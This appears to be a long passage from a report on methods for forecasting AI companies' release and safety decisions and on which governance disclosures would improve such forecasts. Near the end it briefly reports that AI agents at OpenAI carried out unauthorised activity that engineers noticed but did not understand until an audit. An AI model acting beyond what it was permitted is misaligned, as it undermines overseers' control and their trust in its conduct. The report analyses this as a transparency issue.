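Green also describes a role-play involving a handful of competing firms. After New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy played the managers of the new companies to see how they would behave. The result was so unlike what the executives expected that they ignored it. A Contact Energy manager later told Green that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had hurt them.

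These results come from only eight disputes, however many people forecast each one. Green also wrote some of the accounts after the outcome was known, and could have unconsciously included the details that turned out to matter. Such a bias would not explain why role-players beat game theorists, who read the same accounts, but it could make 62% hard to match when forecasting a decision that is still open.

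Outsiders would also struggle to write the roles for an AI company. Green could describe the British Steel managers because a television documentary had covered their decision. Nobody has published anything comparable about a release decision at OpenAI, so a forecaster would have to guess who attends the meeting, what they want and which options they are considering. It would make sense to vary these guesses across several runs of the role-play, for example by giving the head of safety a veto in one run and only an advisory role in another.

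Imagining being Sam Altman is not enough to improve a forecast. Wharton Magazine describes a later test in which people imagined themselves in the roles without acting them out, and their forecasts did not improve. Acting out the roles is slow. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one dispute would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, mostly for writing the description of the dispute. AI systems could play the parts for much less, but Green tested only people.

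### Structured analogies

Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a procedure for predicting a decision from similar cases. Experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. Someone else then works out the forecast from their lists, which makes it harder for the experts to favour the answer they already believed. This is more careful than relying on one similar case, usually the most memorable, as people often do.

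Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tried this on eight conflicts. The table sets their results beside Green's from 2005:

| Method | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Novices using their judgement | 31% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Experts using their judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Role-play | 62% |

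Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time. Working together did not help them. For a forecast about a delayed AI model, the 60% result favours asking someone who has worked on a delayed drug or aircraft over someone who has only read about one.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of experience. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study in which experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt confident about and 41% of the 35 they did not feel confident about.

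### A statistical model against legal experts

The Supreme Court Forecasting Project tested a statistical model against experts before anyone knew the results. In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) explain that they built the model from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six simple facts about each case: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of party responding, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing had argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The 83 experts could use anything they liked. Most were law professors, and 38 had clerked for Supreme Court justices.

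The model correctly predicted whether the court would uphold or reverse the lower court in 75% of 68 cases, while the experts' forecasts were right 59% of the time. But the experts were slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, getting 67.9% right compared with the model's 66.7%.

The experts could predict votes better and outcomes worse because some votes matter more than others. If eight justices split evenly, someone who predicts all eight correctly but gets the ninth wrong has 89% of the votes right and the wrong result. The experts did worst on Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote was often decisive. Similarly, a forecaster may understand most of an AI company's directors and still get a decision wrong by misjudging the one person whose agreement settles it.

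The experts did better than the model in narrow procedural cases that depended on details the model did not include. In one, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to uphold the ruling, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Combining the experts' views also narrowed the model's lead. Martin and colleagues estimate that if each tied panel had included one more expert, the majority view would have been right about 65% of the time, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

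Later research has not shown that either crowds or algorithms are always better forecasters. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that crowds have consistently outperformed algorithms at predicting courts. But when Stiglitz trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court documents, it correctly predicted 82% of cases in the term that began in October 2024, against 76% for the leading crowd. The crowd was still better at predicting individual votes, and because a term has only about sixty cases, the model's lead was about four cases.

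Such a model would be very hard to build for AI companies. They do not publish votes, and their releases are an incomplete record because outsiders don't see most of the AI models they decide to drop. A company may also have made only a few dozen comparable decisions, under leaders and policies that have since changed.

Forecasters can still give every case equal weight, as the model did. The legal experts relied on a few leading precedents, much as people who follow AI keep returning to Altman's dismissal. A forecaster could instead list every known release and delay and record the same few facts about each, such as whether a rival had just launched a model and whether the company had reported a failed safety test. They should choose these facts before looking for a pattern, because with thirty cases one can easily appear by chance.

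### The record on AI companies

The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of the yearly predictions it has made since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its score is 57% if the partly right predictions get half credit, 48% if they get none and 67% if they get full credit. The result therefore depends heavily on the graders, who are also the report's authors. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were right and five partly right.

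The best evidence on companies is a breakdown from July 2026. Its ten predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, with seven right, one partly right and two wrong. Getting seven out of ten right would not be surprising for a forecaster whose long-run success rate on such predictions was anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

These percentages are also a poor measure of calibration, because the report gives no probabilities. The report deliberately predicts unlikely events, so 57% could be a very good result. Many of the mistakes were about timing. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which did happen, but later than predicted.

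Metaculus has asked when OpenAI would launch its main models, and its forecasters gave both a central date and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the launch:

| Model | When forecasters gave the estimate | Central date | Range with a 50% chance | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | By the end of 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Shortly before the launch | 14 August 2025 | 30 July to 12 September 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
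| GPT-6 | October 2025 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | 3 September 2026 |

The 2023 estimate, from Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), was almost a year too early. The question was conditional on whether a deepfake would make major news, but that condition probably made little difference to the date.

A forecast's accuracy means little unless you know when it was made. The final estimate in Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) was off by only a week, but by then The Verge had reported that the model would arrive in August, so the forecasters did not need much foresight. Metaculus also scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open, with zero for someone who treats every possible date as equally likely. The 1,229 forecasters scored 7.0 on this measure, only a little better than if they had known nothing.

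For GPT-6, the error was in the other direction. The central date in *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) was six months too late, and only 16 people had given a forecast. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported the launch on 3 September 2026, about three weeks before the forecast range began.

Whether the GPT-6 range failed depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI began a global rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October, which falls inside the range. However, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that some business and professional customers had to wait another day.

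People betting money did not predict the launch either. A mid-August snapshot in Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* put the chance of a public release by the end of September at 43%, down 13.5 percentage points in a day. OpenAI launched the model two to three weeks later. If that launch counts, the forecast's Brier score is 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But traders had exchanged less than $8,000 on that contract in the previous day, so a few of them could have moved the price.

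In an AI Digest survey described by Epoch AI, 421 people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models during 2025. The typical forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives those forecasts an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Some forecasters had expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

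These two launches and three ratings all involve OpenAI, and the ratings depended on similar advances in its models. They are far too few to show whether forecasters understand AI companies in general. Metaculus' governance questions add only a few more outcomes, and most of those questions resolved "no".

Expert panels have not supplied the missing forecasts of individual developers' decisions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and experienced forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the round from late 2025, which asked about hiring and company valuations but not about releases or safety decisions. The typical expert expected people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies.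 The typical expert also expected the value of leading AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. These forecasts describe the results of thousands of decisions, so they would be of little help in predicting whether one chief executive will delay a model.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become very good forecasters. Developers usually take a model such as ChatGPT or Claude and add software that guides it through lengthy research. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best of these systems and the best human forecasters too close to rank. People took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, and a system from the startup Preseen came third. The same system was 40th partway through the summer contest, which shows how much luck affects a contest of about fifty questions.

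If the trend described in the article continues, the best AI systems would match Metaculus' top professional forecasters around the start of 2027. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so AI systems may already match them.

None of this evidence separates decisions by AI companies from other events. The article's examples from the Cup are about an election in Nepal and an American attack on Iran. Its question closest to this topic was about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Two AI systems put the chance at 1% and 2.2%, but there is no outcome yet to score them against.

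The critics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the article, predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of what happens depends on chance. The same argument applies to a choice a chief executive has not yet made. But AI systems might still do better than people at the reading that forecasting requires. One system consulted 212 sources in five minutes for $8. No human forecaster could consult that many sources every week for every developer.

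Forecasters should be careful about treating these systems as independent. Many run on the same few models and use the same news, so agreement between two of them may be little extra evidence that a forecast is right. Some also run on a model made by the company whose behaviour they are forecasting. There is no clear evidence that this biases the forecasts, but comparing systems built on different companies' models would be sensible.

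### Combining three estimates

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a forecaster wants to know whether Anthropic will announce by the end of March 2027 that, partly for safety reasons, it is stopping or postponing a model's pretraining for at least another 30 days. The following estimates are illustrative.

- **Base rate: 18%.** Anthropic had announced one such delay in the 2.75 years since March 2024. The formula for rare events gives a 16% chance of another in the next four months with a = 0.5, and 20% with a = 1. The forecaster takes the middle.
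- **Structured analogies: 28%.** Experts list four short safety delays in other industries. The company extended the delay in one, which they rate 7 out of 10 for similarity. It did not in the others, which they rate 8, 6 and 4. Weighting the cases by similarity gives 7 / 25.
- **Role-play: 40%.** Four of ten groups decide on a further delay.

One way to combine them is to average their log-odds. For a probability p, this is:

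> log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three values are −1.52, −0.94 and −0.41. Their average is −0.96, which converts back to a probability of about 28%. The ordinary average of the probabilities is almost the same, at 29%.

The two averages differ more when one estimate is extreme. If the base rate had been 2%, the ordinary average would be 23% and the log-odds average 15%. An estimate of zero would make the log-odds average zero, whatever the other estimates were. Giving extreme estimates this much influence is reasonable if the forecaster has strong evidence, but not if they are careless.

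The choice of weights matters less here. Doubling the weight on role-play, because of its better record in Green's tests, would raise the forecast to only 31%. If the experts and the person who wrote the roles had relied on the same news stories, the forecaster might halve the weights on the expert and role-play estimates, which would lower the forecast to 25%.

### Scoring the result

The Brier scores would be:

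| Forecast | Anthropic announces a further delay | Anthropic does not |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Combined, 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Role-play, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Role-play will score best on this question if there is a further delay, and the base rate will score best otherwise, so the combined forecast cannot score best even if its 28% is exactly right. If it is, the combined forecast has an expected score of 0.20, slightly better than 0.21 for the base rate and 0.22 for role-play, but the outcome affects the scores far more than these differences do.

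The result is also weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that the true chance is equally likely to be 28% or 40%. If Anthropic announces a further delay, the probability that 40% was right rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.28), or 59%. Otherwise, it falls to 45%.

Even a run of questions may not be enough to show which of two forecasters is better. If twenty independent events each have a 28% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 28% every time has only a 68% chance of getting a better total score than one who says 40% every time. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 such questions. Decisions by AI companies are not independent, so in practice it would take more.

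With so few outcomes, the reasoning is worth checking as well as the score. Suppose Anthropic announces a further delay, and four role-play groups had predicted one because safety work was behind schedule. If Anthropic gives that reason, the role-play deserves some credit. If the delay follows a break-in that none of the groups had imagined, the 40% forecast still gets the best score, but mostly by luck.

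## Which facts about governance would improve forecasts most

The forecast of a further delay at Anthropic depended on guesses about who attends the company's meetings, what they want and which results would satisfy them. Some of those guesses matter much more than others. A forecaster can estimate how much a missing fact would improve the forecast, and use that estimate to decide which facts to look for or ask a company to publish.

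### Valuing a fact in advance

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will delay its next model, and would raise that to 50% on learning that its safety head holds a veto, or lower it to 10% on learning otherwise. If the two cases are equally likely, finding out which is true lowers the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, an improvement of 0.04.

The same figure comes from averaging the squared changes in the forecast:

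> value of a fact = q₁(p₁ − p)² + q₂(p₂ − p)²

Here p is the current forecast, p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts after each possible answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances of those answers. Both changes are 20 percentage points, so the value is 0.2², or 0.04. The new forecasts must average to the old one, as 50% and 10% do here. If they don't, the forecaster already has a reason to change the forecast.

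Because the changes are squared, a fact that moves the forecast by ten points is worth only a quarter as much as one that moves it by twenty. Unreliability reduces a fact's value just as quickly. Suppose the company publishes a document on the safety head's powers, but such documents are right about who holds power in practice only 75% of the time. The forecast would then be 40% if the document describes a veto and 20% if it rules one out, so the value falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

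Two facts together can improve a forecast by more than the sum of their separate improvements. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing a safety test and, independently, there is a 50% chance that the safety head has a veto. The chance of a delay is 90% if the model fails and there is a veto, and 15% otherwise. Learning only about the veto lowers the forecast's expected Brier score by 0.013, and learning only the test result lowers it by 0.030. Learning both lowers it by 0.072, because a failed test matters most when someone who sees it can stop the release.

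People who use forecasts to make decisions may value facts differently. Suppose the forecast chance of a dangerous release is 30%, and an official will prepare an emergency plan only if it is above 40%. A fact that could move the forecast to 50% might change what the official does. A fact that could move it only to 38% or 22% would slightly improve the forecast's expected score but would not affect the official's decision.

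### What central bankers' votes predict

The best evidence on which facts improve forecasts comes from central banks, where a small committee sets interest rates in private and later publishes some of its deliberations. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that the votes of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee helped to predict its later decisions, even after allowing for what financial markets already expected. Market expectations also shifted once the votes were published.

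*Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy* (Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal, 2012) applied the same method to the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the UK. For each meeting, it subtracted the rate the committee chose from the average rate its members voted for. If a committee of nine leaves the rate at 5% and two members vote for 5.25%, the gap is about 0.06 percentage points. In all five countries, a rate rise at the next meeting was more likely after a positive gap.

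They also looked at meetings where the committee left rates unchanged but at least a quarter of its members dissented. At the next meeting, the committee moved rates in the direction the dissenters wanted 80% of the time in Sweden, 71% in the Czech Republic, 67% in Hungary, 64% in Poland and 54% in the UK. Central banks leave rates unchanged at most meetings, so even 54% makes this level of dissent a strong sign of a coming move. A single dissent was a much less reliable predictor.

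For several years the Czech central bank published how many members had voted each way but not their names, and the votes still helped to predict its decisions. The Polish central bank's votes contained information that markets had lacked, but it published them only after the next meeting, too late to help anyone forecast that meeting. This suggests that an AI company would help forecasters more by promptly publishing the number of objections than by publishing the objectors' names a year later.

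Formal votes can hide most of the disagreement. *The FOMC*, a study of transcripts from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee under Alan Greenspan, found that members officially dissented 7.5% of the time but disagreed about short-term interest rates in roughly 30% of discussions. In *Agree to Disagree*, Tsang and Yang (2023) trained a deep learning model to predict each member's vote by comparing the member's words with the chair's, using 370 of the committee's meetings between 1976 and 2018. Only 6.93% of votes were against the decision, but the model detected frequent unrecorded dissent. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed argued for tighter policy and then voted to leave rates alone. Tsang and Yang also applied the model to the committee's published minutes and found that stock and bond markets reacted to this hidden dissent.

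AI companies seldom put a release to a vote, and a chief executive would rarely lose one. Dissent may still be informative. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee nearly always adopted Alan Greenspan's proposals unchanged. *Voting in Central Banks* describes a model in which the chair proposes only what a large majority will accept. The chair never loses in this model, but some members record reservations, and the voting record still predicts later policy changes.

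### Learning how a decision-maker responds

In February 1994, the Federal Reserve began to announce and explain its changes to interest rates. Swanson (2006), in *Have Increases in Federal Reserve Transparency Improved Private Sector Interest Rate Forecasts?*, measured how far futures prices, which show what traders expect, had been from the actual rate. The table gives the average error in hundredths of a percentage point:

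| How far ahead | From late 1988 or early 1989 to January 1994 | February 1994 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 months | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| 5 months | 61.5 | 25.9 |

Forecasters did not get better at predicting economic growth or inflation in the 1990s, so better methods or an easier economy probably do not explain why their interest rate forecasts improved. Leaks a few days before a meeting could not explain better forecasts five months ahead. Traders' uncertainty about rates six to nine months away did not fall significantly after the Federal Reserve's announcements until the Fed began to explain them.

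Some of the gain disappeared in 2001 and 2002, when the Federal Reserve cut rates quickly and the economy became harder to predict. Swanson still found an improvement after allowing for this, but the trend was about a third weaker. Sellon, using a survey of professional forecasters, found much less improvement at longer horizons. Most of that improvement came between 2003 and 2006, when the Federal Reserve gave explicit guidance about the future path of its policy.

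Swanson distinguishes a transparent decision-maker from a predictable one. Someone who knows exactly how the Federal Reserve responds to inflation still has to forecast inflation. Similarly, a forecaster could know every rule an AI company applies before a release and still be wrong about the release because they didn't foresee the model failing a test.

### Company governance and analysts' forecasts

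Bhat, Hope and Kang (2006), in *Does corporate governance transparency affect the accuracy of analyst forecasts?*, compared 21 countries and found that analysts forecast earnings more accurately where companies disclosed more about their governance, even after accounting for how much financial information the companies disclosed. Governance disclosure mattered more where financial disclosure was poor and where legal enforcement was weak.

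Countries differ in many ways, so a comparison between them cannot show that disclosure caused the accuracy. Liu, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Corporate Governance Reforms and Analyst Forecasts*, used a stronger design that compares changes in places with and without a reform. They studied reforms in 41 countries, most of which made auditors and audit committees more independent. Forecasts became more accurate and less biased after the reforms. But companies also disclosed more and better information, which may have helped analysts more than the changes to auditors and committees did. Myring and Shortridge, in *Corporate Governance And The Quality Of Financial Disclosures*, found only mixed evidence that stronger governance is associated with more accurate forecasts.

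### How far the comparison goes

At both central banks and AI companies, a few people decide in private, one of them usually gets their way, and the others may have doubts that outsiders cannot see. The comparison works best for decisions that AI companies make repeatedly, such as whether to release a model.

The comparison with central banks works less well for timing, because a central bank publishes its meeting dates in advance, while an AI company can decide on any day. Central banks also respond to public statistics, so traders who understood how the Federal Reserve reacted to inflation and unemployment could apply that knowledge to the next set of data. An AI company's test results are usually private. Finally, central banks often want markets to anticipate their decisions, whereas a company may want to surprise its rivals.

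Earnings are an even looser comparison. They add up thousands of sales and costs, so an analyst's forecast can be roughly right, whereas a forecast that a model will be released in June is wrong if the company cancels the model. The analyst studies therefore support the view that governance disclosure generally helps, but they are poor evidence of how much it would help in forecasting a single decision.

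### A ranking

Suppose a forecaster has twenty questions about one company for the coming year: eight about releases and delays, three about training pauses, four about its safety policy, two about leadership and structure, and three about governments and investors. The table shows estimates of how far each kind of fact would typically move the relevant forecasts. Squaring that change and multiplying by the number of questions gives the total reduction in Brier scores.

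| Fact | Forecasts it would improve | Typical change in points | Questions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop what | Releases, pauses, safety policy | 12 | 15 | 0.22 |
| Tests before release, with pass marks | Releases and delays | 15 | 8 | 0.18 |
| Recorded dissent and overruled warnings | Releases, pauses, safety policy | 10 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Internal deployment dates | Release dates | 18 | 4 | 0.13 |
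| How often decisions changed after a challenge | Releases and pauses | 9 | 11 | 0.09 |
| Past policy changes and exceptions | Safety policy | 13 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Contract terms with investors and governments | Structure, governments, investors | 11 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Split of computing power and staff | Releases and pauses | 6 | 11 | 0.04 |

The changes are estimated by judgement, and small adjustments would reorder neighbouring rows. If pass marks moved forecasts by 17 points instead of 15, they would come first. The values also shouldn't be added up, because some facts overlap and others are worth more together.

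Knowing **who can stop what** would improve forecasts most because it affects many forecasting questions and changes slowly, so one good disclosure could stay useful for a year or more. Outsiders already know some of the formal rights to block decisions. The missing information is mostly about training and internal deployment, and about whether anyone has used such a right against the chief executive's wishes.

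**Tests and pass marks** would have been the most useful governance facts for forecasting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld after it did worse than its predecessor on two alignment evaluations. Suppose a forecaster had known beforehand that the model had to at least match its predecessor on these evaluations, and had estimated a 30% chance that it would not. Combining that with the 5% chance that OpenAI's published framework would stop the release gives about a 34% chance that the model would be withheld, compared with the 19% that public information supported. The Brier score would have been 0.44 instead of 0.65. The test results would have helped far more, but companies seldom publish those before deciding whether to release a model.

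**Recorded dissent** has the best supporting evidence, which comes from central banks, and it can warn of a change before leaders have decided to make one. Suppose staff formally object before 60% of the safety-policy decisions that a company later reverses and 20% of those that stand. An objection would then raise the forecast probability of a reversal from 10% to 25%. An overruled warning is especially useful if it names a specific danger, because later events may prove the objector right and strengthen their position.

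**Internal deployment dates** would help with fewer questions but could change those forecasts a lot. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company releases a model this quarter, and a one-in-three chance that its employees are already using it. Learning that they are would raise the release forecast to 56%, and learning that they aren't would lower it to 17%. That makes the date worth about 0.034, almost as much as the veto in the earlier example. It would help little in forecasting whether the company will keep a promise or change its leadership.

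**The number of decisions that changed after a challenge** would give forecasters a base rate. They can't get it from public events, because announced delays don't show how many decisions were challenged or how many of those changed. If a company reported that it had changed 6 out of 40 challenged decisions, Laplace's rule would put the chance that it changes the next one at 7/42, or about 17%. This figure ranks below dissent because it describes challenges in general rather than the one under way.

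Anyone can already find past policy changes by comparing the published versions, so most of what forecasters could still gain would come from learning when companies made exceptions to their policies. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report cases in which their internal procedures did not work or were not adopted. A forecaster who learned that a company had waived its own testing rule three times in a year would trust its next promise much less. But the proposal would send these reports only to governments, other developers and selected experts, and details of upcoming training runs only to governments, so officials could make better forecasts than the public.

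**Contract terms** will usually be unsurprising, but an occasional clause could change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a company changes its corporate structure, and a 5% chance that an unpublished investment contract contains a deadline that would raise this to 60%. Reading the contract would reduce the forecast's expected squared error by 0.013, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the case where the deadline exists. A forecaster could also use any terms that let a company defer payments for computing power to estimate how much a pause would cost.

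**The split of computing power and staff** comes last because it is often hard to interpret. A company that moves a hundred engineers to safety work may have become more cautious, or it may be fixing a problem so that it can release sooner. Figures covering several years would be more useful, because a steady fall in safety's share would be hard to explain away.

### *Who Can Say No?* as a forecasting aid

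In October 2026, *Who Can Say No?* proposed a way for companies to publish several of these facts. Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted to make companies accountable, not easier to forecast. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms for saying no, from the Roman veto to the cord that stops a Toyota production line, but presents them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

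They ask every company to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the company have the power to stop a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What happens once AI systems are developing new ones too quickly for people to review?

An answer counts only if it names a decision-maker, gives a date and a number that others can measure, and describes a stopping procedure that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stopping procedure can say so instead.

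The tested stop is the most valuable requirement for forecasting because it narrows the gap between formal and actual power. In the earlier example, a document that was right 75% of the time was worth 0.01. If an observed test raised its reliability to 95%, the forecasts after each answer would be 48% and 12%, and the value would rise to 0.03. A drill is still weaker evidence than a real stop, since a board can use an undisputed power and then have to retreat within days, as OpenAI's did after dismissing Altman.

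Even a refusal to answer would be informative. Suppose half of companies have a working veto, and 80% of those would give a full answer, compared with 30% of the others. If a company doesn't give a full answer, the chance that it has a working veto falls from 50% to 22%.

### Decision records

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to write a decision record before acting on any important decision. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened. Records would cover releases and also earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

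An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary giving the decision-maker's name, the outcome, and whether anyone had objected. The objectors' names would stay private so that junior staff could speak freely. The Czech votes suggest that forecasters would lose little from this, since unnamed dissent was still informative. They would lose more from not knowing why someone objected, because an engineer who objected might have feared a catastrophe or disliked the launch date.

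Publishing records could also change what people say. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to release full transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. According to Horváth and colleagues' summary, members had less incentive to voice dissent afterwards. Greenspan had warned the Senate that publicity would make the record bland. If an AI company's records were published, its staff might settle their arguments in private conversations and record only the agreement.

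Dissent can also become a ritual. If a company requires an objection to every decision, objections might precede 95% of the decisions it later reverses and 90% of those it keeps. A recorded objection would then barely change a forecast of whether a decision will be reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. That count is harder to inflate with empty objections, though a company could still do so by planning trivial changes in advance.

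A summary published on the day of a release comes too late to help forecast that release, though it would help with the next one. Records of choices made before the release could help sooner. If OpenAI had published in August which evaluations it had chosen for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could have learned that alignment results might block the model.

### Two clocks

To answer the third question, companies would publish two durations for each new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to finish a review whose contents it fixed beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a growing gap between the two as a warning that companies are starting new models before anyone has dealt with the problems of the last one, but they do not consider any particular ratio safe.

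A forecaster who knew only the clocks would know that people inside the company are under pressure, but not how they will respond. The clocks become much more useful when combined with the paper's rule for what a company must finish before its next major step. Suppose a review takes eight weeks, and a company plans to start its next training run two weeks after the review begins. If its rule requires a finished review, the company must delay the run by six weeks, shorten the review or break the rule. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that the company keeps both the rule and the full review can put the chance of a six-week delay at 60% or more, before anyone announces anything.

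This is the paper's closest equivalent to the Federal Reserve's explicit guidance, and it has the same weakness, since the company can change the rule. Until an independent supervisor exists, the company would also run both clocks itself, so it could start the first one late or define the review narrowly.

A third duration that would help forecasters is the time a company takes to understand the significance of unauthorised activity its staff have already seen. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If a delay of about two months is typical, the latest two months of a company's record will look safer than they were. One incident cannot show what is typical, so companies would have to record the delay each time.

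The disclosures proposed in *Who Can Say No?* would therefore provide the top row of the ranking, much of the information on dissent and challenges, and some of the information on tests. They would include very little about contracts, computing power or staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for governance information rather than details of model capabilities so that the first company to publish gives little away to its rivals.

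If one company did publish, forecasters could use Swanson's method to test whether this improved their forecasts. They would forecast that company's decisions, and similar decisions by companies that had published nothing, before and after it published. If only the forecasts about the first company improved, its disclosures would probably be the reason. Because rivals copy each other, the disclosures might also improve forecasts about the other companies somewhat, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

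## What companies must disclose and what stays hidden

Until companies publish decision records, forecasters have to rely on legally required disclosures, what comes out in court and what companies volunteer. Very little of this identifies who can stop a release or a training run, the information that would help forecasters most.

### Laws in California, New York and Europe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its strictest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with over 10^26 operations. These companies must write, publish and implement a safety framework (official summary on CalMatters). The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis for the California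 Legislature.

The framework must describe the company's internal governance and explain how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. But the law does not require the company to name whoever makes those decisions, so a reference to "senior leadership" would probably be enough. The rule on changes is more useful to forecasters. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons.

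The more revealing information goes only to officials. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months, along with reports of serious incidents. The public cannot obtain either through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. If the first report covered four incidents among six companies, a forecaster could calculate a base rate of 0.67 incidents per company-year but would not know whether one company was responsible for all four.

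New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows California's law. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules. The regulator could therefore ask for more detail about governance later without a new law.

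The European Union asks companies for the most detail about their decisions. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, including the board. Before releasing a model, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release, describes how they decided on it and lists the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to the decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, but the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

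The law firm ZwillGen gives California's penalties and deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two states' laws. New York can fine repeat offenders more heavily:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
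| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Even a $3 million penalty would hardly matter to a company with computing contracts worth hundreds of billions. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion.

### Securities filings and court evidence

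Since its listing in November, Anthropic has had to report to investors every quarter and announce certain events within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, Anthropic must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. This requirement does not apply to the resignation of a head of safety, or of one of the trustees who choose most of the directors.

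Anthropic will also have to publish a yearly statement on how it pays its top executives. Forecasters could then see whether bonuses depend on revenue, safety or neither.

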